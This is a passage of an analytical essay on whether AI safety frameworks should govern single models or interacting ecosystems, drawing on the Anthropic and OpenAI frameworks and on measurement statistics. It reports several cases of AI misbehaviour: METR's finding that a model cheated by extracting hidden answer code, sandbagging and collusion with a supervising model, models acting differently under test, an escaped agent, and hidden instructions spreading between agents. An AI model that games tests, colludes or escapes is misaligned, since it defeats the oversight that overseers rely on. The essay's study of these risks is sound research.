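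Doubts about realism also apply to tests of single models. Li and colleagues found that the realism of a test environment affects how safe an agent appears. They also ran twelve models through four sets of safety tests and found no evidence that the models' rankings were consistent across the four. A defender who rejects group tests as artificial therefore has to explain why a developer should trust its tests of single models.

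The objection about realism is strongest against the pricing experiments and Microsoft's simulated market. It is weaker against the findings on shared errors because, although exam questions are unlike most real work, models that share training data in the laboratory will also share it in a hospital. It is weakest against the risk that someone will misuse models in combination, because an attacker can choose the conditions and keep trying until something works.

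Perhaps the defender's best reply is that safety frameworks deal with severe harm, which none of these experiments produced, and that overpriced products are a matter for competition law. This is a good reason to leave ordinary pricing out of Tarn's framework, but a weaker reason to ignore shared errors when Tarn uses several models to detect dangerous requests. Its protection against severe misuse may then depend on those models making different mistakes. Tarn also still needs to consider how an attacker might combine Tarn-4 with another model, since its framework already covers cyberattacks.

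## Whether risk from many interacting models can be measured

A defender of the single model can accept that individually safe models may be dangerous together and still think a developer should leave that danger out of its framework until someone can measure it. A company that restricts a product or halts a training run has to justify the cost. Tarn can point to the practice networks that Tarn-4 broke into, but it has no comparable figure for the danger of a million agents from twenty companies interacting. According to the measurement premise, any figure it offered would be a guess, which is a poor basis for restricting a product or halting a training run.

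### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI makes measurability a formal condition in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. The company tracks an ability, and tests for it at each covered deployment, only if the risk it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Each of these five criteria would exclude some ecosystem risks.

A risk is plausible if someone can identify a chain of causes that leads from frontier AI to severe harm. This excludes failures that nobody has thought of, which may be common when interactions between models cause the harm. But people can describe some of the failures that interactions cause in advance. Darius and colleagues described how trading agents in an electricity grid might all follow one another and make prices unstable.

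A risk counts as measurable only if tests of a model's abilities "closely track the potential for the severe harm", which is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "measurable". If a thousand hospitals rely on Tarn-4, the damage from one flaw depends largely on the number of hospitals, which Tarn can count from its customer list. But that number is not an ability of the model, so the criterion could exclude the risk even though Tarn can measure the main factor exactly.

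Overbooked restaurants clearly fall short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but high prices might meet its financial threshold, which starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. Americans spend roughly $20 trillion a year on goods and services, so if pricing agents raised every price by 1%, it would cost them about $200 billion a year, though most of that money would go to sellers rather than be lost.

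An outcome is net new if nobody could bring it about, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. Automated trading programs reacting to one another had already helped cause a crash on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A similar crash among AI agents would be net new only if it were larger or easier for someone to cause.

The last criterion requires harm that people feel immediately or have no feasible way to repair. Darius and colleagues distinguish sudden catastrophes, such as a widespread blackout, from slow erosion, such as growing polarisation on social media. A blackout could meet the criterion, but slow erosion would meet it only if the damage became impossible to undo.

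OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows that a risk may be assessable even if a developer leaves it out of its safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by other means, including investigating misuse and limiting political campaigning. A year later, its Frontier Governance Framework covered harmful manipulation (OpenAI, 2026).

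The Preparedness Framework also covers dangers that OpenAI can't yet measure well, called Research Categories. For each, OpenAI promises to work out how the harm could happen, develop better tests and publish summaries where feasible. The category Undermining Safeguards includes a model that colludes with another model assigned to supervise it. Another category is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. If OpenAI can't overcome sandbagging, it may assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability instead of relying on the score.

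None of the five Research Categories covers an ecosystem, but OpenAI could add such a category without abandoning its criteria. The strong form of the measurement premise, which would keep unmeasured risks out of a framework altogether, is therefore stricter than OpenAI's own rules. TNW's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that outside organisations will help revise the framework, so those rules may change.

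### What 3,000 clean runs can prove

Single models are easier to test because testers can repeat a trial. Tarn can start Tarn-4 in the same state thousands of times, give it the same kind of task, and restore the practice network after each run.

Suppose Tarn wants to know how often its hospital assistant deletes a patient record it should have kept. In 3,000 realistic repairs, it never does. The true rate may still be above zero, because Tarn may have been lucky.

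If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no deletions in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Tarn can ask how high p could be before a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean runs, Tarn can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

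A limit of 0.1% may not be low enough. If the assistants carry out a million repairs a day, that rate would mean 1,000 deleted records a day. To bring the limit down to one in a million, Tarn would need 3 million clean runs. This is expensive, but a developer can run many copies at once.

The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use. OpenAI conceded in December 2026 that it wants to know how its models behave in far more situations than it can ever test. A model may notice that it is being tested and change its behaviour. OpenAI uses AI agents to search for ways to make its models misbehave, but what they find depends on their methods, access and resources, and does not show how often those problems occur in real work.

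### What goes wrong with an ecosystem

The same method gives a much weaker result for all the agents that hospitals, suppliers and insurers use, because there is only one real healthcare system to observe. If it goes ten years without a collapse caused by agents, and each year counts as an independent trial, the equation above gives an upper limit of about 26% on the yearly chance of such a collapse, which is too high to be reassuring.

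The ten years are not really repeated trials either, because by the tenth year the agents will run on models that did not exist in the first, and some of the companies will have changed too. Tarn-4's weights, by contrast, stay the same until Tarn changes them.

Failures may also depend on one another. Suppose Tarn simulates 30 hospital networks with 100 agents in each, and no agent does any harm. It has watched 3,000 agents, but if all the agents in a network tend to fail together, it has only 30 independent trials. The upper limit then rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

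Tarn also lacks much of the data. It can read the messages its assistants receive, but it can't see the instructions a supplier gave its own agent or how often a rival's assistant fails in another hospital.

These obstacles are serious for measuring the real ecosystem, but Tarn can avoid several of them in a simulation by counting each whole network as one trial. If it runs 3,000 separate networks and none collapses, it can put the same 0.1% limit on the rate of collapse in networks of that kind. With 100 agents in each network, this would take 300,000 agents instead of 3,000. Lee's pricing experiment worked the same way but ran each market only 20 times. Even if a problem had never appeared in those runs, its true rate could have been as high as 14%.

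A simulated network may differ from a real one, but a practice network also differs from the networks attackers will face. Tarn can repeat its tests of Tarn-4, but it can release the model only once. Whether a trial can be repeated therefore depends more on whether it takes place in the laboratory or in the world than on whether it involves one model or a group.

### How much scores for one model can vary

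The measurement premise also requires tests of single models to be reliable enough to base decisions on. Two results from 2026 show how much such tests depend on the testers' choices.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. With that second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at the setting with no reasoning effort, well above its best score with the standard one.

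Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the other harness to see what a model can do with features designed by its own developer. A developer that wants to know how dangerous a model could be should give more weight to the higher score.

People can easily confuse the two. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the 7.8% came from the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness.

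Scoring rules can matter even more than the harness. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR scored attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon |
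|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

The 95% confidence interval for the middle estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Another difficulty, according to The Decoder, is that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

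METR nevertheless combined other test scores from OpenAI with the long-term trend in AI progress, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for speeding up AI research. This was a reasonable way to use imperfect evidence. But a defender of single-model governance who accepts such a judgement for one model can't reject an estimate for a group of models merely because it is rough and needs expert judgement.

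The disagreement that Li and colleagues found between safety tests is harder to interpret. The four rankings of models scored 0.10 for agreement, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Some disagreement is expected, because the tests covered three different kinds of risk and a model may handle one better than another. The result is a good reason to distrust any single ranking of models by safety, but it does not prove that the individual tests are bad.

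A defender can fairly reply that these problems can be fixed. If ARC Prize names the harness and the reasoning setting, another tester can repeat the experiment and should get a similar score. No one can describe the conditions of a whole economy so completely. Single models therefore have a real advantage, but it is smaller when they are compared with a group of 100 agents in a simulation than with every agent in use.

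### What finance learned to estimate

Banks present a similar problem, because a bank that looks sound by itself may still endanger others. A common measure of a bank's own risk is value at risk, the loss it should exceed only rarely, such as in one week out of 100.

The economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed CoVaR, the value at risk of the whole financial system when a particular bank is in a given condition. They calculate it with the bank in distress and again with the bank in its normal state. The difference, ΔCoVaR, estimates how much worse the system's bad weeks are when that bank is in trouble.

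Consider two imaginary banks that look equally risky by themselves:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own value at risk | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| The system's value at risk when the bank is in its normal state | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| The system's value at risk when the bank is in distress | $90 billion | $50 billion |
| ΔCoVaR | $50 billion | $10 billion |

A supervisor who assessed each bank separately would treat them alike, even though trouble at Bank A is associated with much larger losses elsewhere. Adrian and Brunnermeier found that real banks' own value at risk was a poor guide to their ΔCoVaR. That is evidence, at least in finance, against judging a system by assessing its parts separately.

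ΔCoVaR does not show that one bank causes the others' losses, since a falling market could put Bank A in distress and hurt the other banks too. The estimate also needs a long record, because severe losses are rare. Finance has such a record because listed banks' shares are priced every trading day and the banks publish accounts. Economists can therefore calculate ΔCoVaR without the banks' permission.

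AI has no comparable record. Suppose a researcher had measured, on each of 1,000 days, how badly Tarn's assistant performed and what share of all hospitals lost service. If the assistant's worst 5% of days count as distress, the researcher has 50 days to study. To estimate the share of hospitals losing service that is exceeded on only one in 20 of those days, the researcher would rely on the two or three days when the most hospitals lost service. A storm on one of them could distort the estimate, and Tarn would probably have replaced Tarn-4 long before the 1,000 days were over.

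Stress tests are easier to adapt because they don't require anyone to estimate how likely a disaster is. Regulators describe a severe recession and work out how much each bank would lose in it. In 2009 US regulators did this for the 19 largest banks and concluded that ten needed a total of about $75 billion more capital. The regulators needed detailed records of the banks' loans and other assets, a common way of valuing losses, and the authority to demand the information.

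Developers could try something similar with a shared scenario in which attackers take over a medical supplier's agent and use it to send a hidden instruction to every hospital. Each developer would test its own assistants in the same simulated hospital and report how many obeyed the instruction, how many passed it on, and how long staff took to stop them. The results would be comparable even if no developer showed its model to a rival.

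Stress tests have well-known weaknesses that an AI version would share. Adding up each bank's losses can miss what happens when many banks sell the same assets and push down their prices. Agents could also make a problem worse by reacting to one another, so developers would need a second round in which they exchanged recorded messages or connected their assistants. A test can also use the wrong scenario. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 assumed low interest rates, but rates rose sharply, and Silicon Valley Bank, which had not yet had to take the test, failed in March 2023.

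Darius and colleagues trace the term "systemic risk" to finance, but argue that each field has its own patterns of interaction, and that the pattern behind a financial collapse probably won't occur elsewhere. AI developers can borrow the idea of shared scenarios and comparable records from finance, but they would have to find out for themselves how trouble spreads among agents.

### Early measurements of groups of agents

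Some of this work has begun. Darius and colleagues developed Agentology, a graphical language for diagramming the structure and behavior of groups of interacting AI systems. Such a diagram can help researchers decide which connections to test, but it does not estimate risk.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack measured a group of agents. Wijk and colleagues chose 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to one coordinator, which gave an estimate of how far that coordinator's influence reached. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. That range is wide, but it still shows that the coordinator mattered, and a larger sample would narrow it.

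They could do this because one company held all the records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's new outside assessors may see unfinished versions of its models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. With similar access, outsiders could measure how often OpenAI's agents contact one another without permission, but they still could not see how those agents affect another developer's agents.

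Kim and colleagues were able to compare shared errors across many developers' models because records of the models' answers already existed. Their figure of 60% for matching wrong answers describes a population of models rather than any one model. It is also a better measurement than many single-model tests provide, since it comes from 71 models and thousands of questions.

Researchers can also gather useful figures without studying agents. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI disclosed 304 critical findings in Linux, a widely used operating system, to its maintainers and proposed repairs. Researchers could count how many of these flaws remain open after a month and how many hospitals have installed the repairs. Both counts would help them estimate how much danger a model with the same hacking ability would add.

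### Three meanings of "cannot be measured"

The claim that ecosystem risk cannot be measured is most convincing for the yearly probability of an unprecedented collapse among constantly changing agents. But nobody can reliably estimate the yearly probability that Tarn-4 will help someone kill thousands of people either. Tarn tests for an ability that would contribute to such an attack and uses judgement for the rest. OpenAI's criterion of measurability requires only tests that closely track the potential for harm. If such tests are enough for one model, a defender of the single model as the unit to govern can't demand a full probability for a group of models.

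Developers could measure many smaller risks but have not done so yet. Tarn can test 100 copies of its own assistant in a simulated hospital. It can also pay for access to rivals' models and add them to the test, as Lee did with inexpensive models from four companies. These tests would leave much uncertain, but Tarn could start them without new theory or anyone else's records.

Measuring some risks requires information from more than one developer. Suppose a hidden instruction is spreading among hospital assistants. In tests, each Tarn assistant that obeys it passes it to 0.4 others on average, while each obeying assistant from a rival developer passes it to 1.5. If both kinds are equally common and equally likely to obey, and they contact one another at random, the overall average is 0.95. Each round of messages reaches slightly fewer assistants than the last, and the instruction dies out.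 If the rival instead supplies 70% of the assistants, the average rises to 1.17, and the instruction keeps spreading.

Tarn can't tell from its figure of 0.4 alone which of these will happen. It also needs the rival's figure and the two companies' market shares. But each developer can find its own figure with a fairly ordinary test, and the final calculation is easy. The evidence therefore supports the claim that one developer can't measure this kind of risk by itself, which is much weaker than the claim that nobody can.

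The defender can still argue that such rough figures should not automatically stop a release. In this example, an error of a few hundredths could change the prediction from a message that dies out to one that spreads. Tarn could reasonably treat a figure near 1 as a reason to test more, limit which agents its assistants accept instructions from, or watch for unusual messages. These precautions are much less drastic than withholding Tarn-4, so weaker evidence can justify them.

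## What one developer can promise when rivals do not follow

Suppose Tarn's leaders conclude that their next model needs safeguards that will take two years to build. If they stop work until the safeguards are ready, rivals might carry on and build equally capable models with less care. A defender of the single model can therefore argue that a safety framework should promise only what one company can usefully do alone. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy for similar reasons in February 2026.

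### The pause Anthropic had promised

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. If its models became too capable for its existing safeguards, Anthropic would pause training or delay release. Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), published by the research organisation GovAI.

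The promise always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to admit how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to act.

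Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had switched on in May 2025.

### Plans for one company and recommendations for all

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July, covers four dangers. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every leading developer should do. The two lists differ most for these two:

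| What AI systems could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the scarce experts needed to create new chemical or biological weapons | Extend safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats | Make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model |
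| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, and publish the findings with outside review | Make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, and no insider, including the chief executive, will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |

For the other two dangers, help with known weapons and sabotage by AI systems, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard itself but does not guarantee it.

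Anthropic gives two reasons for not promising the stricter measures, and they support different conclusions. The first is that it may be unable to carry them out. Its announcement of the new version (Anthropic, 2026) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that RAND's highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so this reason fits the control premise.

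But Anthropic can always stop training, whether or not it can build perfect security. Only its other reason explains why it won't promise to stop: pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen. Its argument is a prediction about how rivals, customers and researchers would react, so nobody can check it by testing Anthropic's models.

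### Ten developers at 1% each

A simple calculation shows why each developer can think its own restraint achieves little. Imagine ten developers, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

With nine developers the danger would be about 8.6%, so the tenth adds only about 0.9 percentage points. Tarn can count itself as the tenth, but so can each of the others, and all ten can truthfully say that about 90% of the danger would remain without them.

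If Tarn alone halves its risk, the total falls only to 9.1%, compared with 4.9% if all ten developers do so. Each developer would pay the full cost of its own safeguards and see little change in the total, although all of them would be much safer if all ten adopted them.

However, Tarn adds almost as much risk with nine rivals as it would alone, even though its share of the total is much smaller. If it were the only developer in the world, it would add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of catastrophe. With nine rivals, it adds 0.9. Anyone who thinks 1 point is too much for a lone company to impose has little reason to accept 0.9 from a company with competitors.

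The answer changes if the risks are not independent. Suppose the only danger is one group of attackers who want to build a weapon and have a 1% chance of succeeding this year. If any of the ten models would serve them equally well, the total risk is 1% instead of 9.6%. If Tarn withdraws its model, the attackers use another, and the total stays at 1%. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore zero, even though the attackers would have no model to use if all ten withdrew.

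Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, relied on something like this second case when he defended the new policy. He said it made no sense to stop if others were going ahead and "we're not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem", as thezvi quotes him in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. That claim can be true of an ability that attackers can already get elsewhere. It is much less plausible for the danger that a company's own agents will escape or sabotage its work, because that danger is no smaller when a rival's agents do the same.

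A pause can also change the risk from other developers. In the example of ten independent developers, suppose Tarn stops and its customers and researchers move to a careless rival. If that rival's yearly risk rises from 1% to 2%, the total returns to about 9.6%. Tarn has then given up its business without reducing the total risk, which is the outcome Anthropic fears.

But Tarn's presence might make its rivals hurry. If competition from Tarn raises each of the other nine from 1% to 1.2%, the total with Tarn is about 11.2%. If Tarn stopped and the others slowed down again, the total would fall by 2.5 points, far more than the 1% Tarn would estimate from its own tests. These figures are invented. The case against a lone pause depends on which effect is larger, which nobody knows, and a developer has an interest in believing that its absence would make things worse.

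### When Anthropic can point to its rivals

Anthropic's rules make it harder for the company to excuse a model's risk by pointing to the risk from other developers' models. Its Risk Reports, which cover the company as well as its models, have to analyse the absolute risk from each threat that remains after safeguards. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

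Extra requirements apply if Anthropic judges that the absolute risk from the industry is high and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively low. It must then explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', as far as it knows;
- how that comparison affected its assessment of risk;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models in use or advancing them; and
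- what it has done to warn the public and encourage suitable regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body, must explicitly approve it too. This at least prevents two executives from deciding alone. Their approval is a weaker check than an outsider's would be, and thezvi sees little reason to put much faith in the Trust, given its membership and Anthropic's past conduct.

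Anthropic also makes three promises that depend on what its competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models. A model meets this definition if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it has coincided with a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automated research plausibly explains.

- Anthropic is ahead. If it has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
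- Competitors are careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk. It will delay its own work if necessary.
- A competitor has a better safeguard. If Anthropic could match a significant improvement at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay anything.

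None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with one careless competitor. The second promise applies only if *all* the relevant competitors are careful, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from it. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision to its leaders when commercial pressure is greatest.

The promises also require Anthropic to know which situation it is in, and it admits that it will often have too little information to tell.

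### OpenAI's clause and its call for shared standards

OpenAI made room for careless rivals in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself for that kind of ability. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened, and may then make the change only if it:

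- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change; and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition keeps OpenAI above the level of its worst rival, but allows it to be only slightly above. The condition about overall risk is stricter, though much depends on how "meaningfully" is interpreted. In the example of ten independent developers, if Tarn weakened its safeguards and its risk rose from 1% to 1.5%, the total would rise by less than half a percentage point. Tarn might call that insignificant. If all ten made the same judgement, the total would rise from 9.6% to 14%.

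OpenAI's clause can only loosen its duties, whereas a competitor's good conduct can also tighten Anthropic's. But OpenAI can use the clause only after confirming what a rival has done, while Anthropic's new policy leaves out the strictest measures even if no rival has behaved badly.

OpenAI may seldom be able to confirm that its safeguards are better than a rival's, or that a rival has no meaningful safeguards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman write that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and they give the September halt as an example.

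Altman and Brockman want all leading developers to share standards for passing the capability thresholds they propose, and to accept a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limit could rise as safety techniques and people's abilities improve. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor a model, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. OpenAI has also decided to publish its models' perplexity over time, although those figures are commercially sensitive, so that developers can begin to compare their progress.

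If rivals had to meet a shared standard, a careful company would lose less ground to them and have better evidence about whether they were meeting it. But a standard that developers only promise to follow leaves each of them with the same temptation as before. OpenAI's proposal also does not settle what a careful developer should do while others refuse to join.

Altman suggested in September that developers could do a good deal without waiting for one another. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness, and that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before giving the public more confidence in their conduct.

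### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, led the rewrite. He defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing for himself rather than the company. He says he wanted the policies to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals.

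Karnofsky's main argument against a lone pause concerns what he calls the "grey zone", where a developer can show convincingly neither that the risk from its models is low nor that it is high. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a convincing case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial among other efforts, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in this zone would have little evidence to show governments or rivals, and Karnofsky thinks most people would see the pause as a false alarm. He also believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity.

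Karnofsky also argues that the old promise made honest assessment harder. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to stop work for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic actually reached an unreasonable conclusion. His testimony is useful because he had little to gain by admitting this. The same problem applies to any framework in which a company interprets tests whose bad results would hurt it.

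He thinks goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Under the old policy, teams across the company worked together to make models resist attempts to extract help with weapons, and Anthropic achieved protection he believes it would not have had without that goal. But the goal of resisting state hackers seemed so remote that it created little urgency. The new policy therefore includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals against which Anthropic grades its own progress.

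### What the critics dispute

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They point out that Anthropic used to start with strict future safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did not follow. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. They worry that this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a convincing signal that the danger was real because it would have required a sacrifice, and they expect much less alarm from a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk but defends the release.

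They still prefer the new policy to the alternatives. Anthropic could have honored its promise and fallen behind, or left the promise in place until it applied and then used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They think it is better to be honest about a promise the company was unlikely to keep. But they argue that Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. They add that, by its own logic, Anthropic should also campaign harder for regulation.

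Other critics care more about the broken promise. thezvi quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had insisted that the conditions under which the company would pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, now says that he and other employees presented the commitments as firmer than they should have. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company accountable for having made the promise.

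In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, critics noted that an earlier report by Karnofsky had described commitments to delay development if safeguards were not ready. The same report had also suggested exceptions for cases in which a less careful developer was close to building more capable models. So Karnofsky had not hidden the exception, but many people who heard about the policy from Anthropic's staff had good reason to think the company would pause even if its rivals did not.

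thezvi also objects that the new policy weakens everyone else's willingness to accept costs. If the company best known for caution says that lone restraint is pointless, its rivals have an excuse to show none. A related worry comes from Chris Painter of METR, who fears that without a fixed point at which work must stop, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

Karnofsky doubted that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's halt in September 2026 and Anthropic's training delay the same year suggest that a developer can exercise some caution alone. But OpenAI had a clear reason to stop, since an agent had already escaped, and both delays were far shorter than the years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might have required.

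### Whether the single model is still the unit

Anthropic explains its change by saying that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". That is close to what critics of the single model have been saying. If Tarn's duties depend on how capable and careful its rivals are and how they would respond to a pause, Tarn can't work them out by assessing Tarn-4 alone.

The best reply is that a developer can take its surroundings into account without becoming responsible for them. A ship's captain studies the weather to decide whether to sail, but is not responsible for the weather. Similarly, Tarn can use what it knows about rivals to judge how much danger Tarn-4 would add, and then make promises only about Tarn-4. Anthropic follows this pattern when it separates its own plans from its recommendations. It judges the industry's risk to decide what to do with its own models, and does not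 claim to control anyone else's.

This argument is a good defence of limiting what a developer must promise, but it gives weaker support to the conclusion that a framework need not assess anything wider than a single model. Tarn cannot control its rivals, but it still has to assess what they are likely to do, especially since they will react to what Tarn does.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with the measurement premise. Tarn can't say that its marginal risk is small without estimating the risk that would exist if Tarn were absent, and that is an estimate of ecosystem risk. If the estimate is good enough to excuse Tarn from a burdensome safeguard, it is good enough to include in Tarn's framework when it supports more caution. A defender who thinks such estimates are worthless could propose a simpler rule, under which Tarn keeps the absolute risk from its own models below a fixed level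 whatever its rivals do. That rule would preserve the single model as the unit, but it is very close to the promise that Anthropic gave up.

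## Whether this risk should be left to regulators

A developer that fears falling behind its rivals if it alone holds back has good reason to want a rule that binds them too. According to the division-of-labour premise, developers should look after their own models, and public bodies should deal with the risks that arise among many companies.

### The case for public bodies

Suppose Tarn's hospital assistants and an insurer's agents keep "correcting" each other's entries until some patients' records are unusable. Neither company can see the other's records, but a regulator with the right powers could demand both sets. It could also require every developer to make the same repair, so that no company would lose customers by going first.

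Some repairs also burden people who have no say in Tarn's decisions. If agents had to wait an hour before acting on one another's messages, errors would spread more slowly, but urgent drug orders would take longer. Tarn's engineers may be able to estimate both effects, but they have no authority to decide how much delay patients everywhere should accept. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) argues that a standard for acceptable performance is legitimate only if it comes from a suitable institution or process, such as an expert group or a democratic body.

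They also give a reason for outsiders to run some of the tests. If a company uses a test often, it will start to train its models to do well on it, and the score then stops being a good guide to safety. An independent tester can keep the test secret from the company.

Developers could make agreements among themselves instead of relying on regulators, but competition law makes this risky. US law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they sell, and a joint promise to delay new models could look like such an agreement. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, treat this legal risk as one companies can reduce. If a law required the delay, companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another, which would remove much of the risk.

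### How researchers divide the work

Weidinger and colleagues, all then at Google DeepMind, divide safety evaluation into three layers. Capability tests measure the AI system itself, such as how often it makes false statements. Human interaction tests measure whether people using a particular product believe those statements. Systemic impact evaluations measure effects on society, such as whether people lose trust in the news.

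They give developers the main responsibility for testing capabilities, and think the companies that build products on a model are best placed to study how people use those products. Governments and other outside groups are often best placed to evaluate systemic impact, because they have specialist knowledge of fields such as finance and public health and can follow effects over many years. Governments are also responsible for public safety.

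Weidinger and colleagues support the division-of-labour premise less strongly than this suggests, because they write that everyone involved usually has some responsibility at every layer, and that one company often both develops a model and sells products built on it. Such a company may hold private data on how people use its products, which puts it in "a key position" to evaluate systemic impact. Tarn is such a company, since it trained Tarn-4 and sells the hospital assistant.

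Other researchers at Google DeepMind later described a narrower role for developers. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider severe risks from artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that matches highly skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical work. They focus on misuse, in which a user sets out to cause harm, and misalignment, in which the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They leave out structural risks, as well as mistakes, which they think ordinary safety engineering can make rare.

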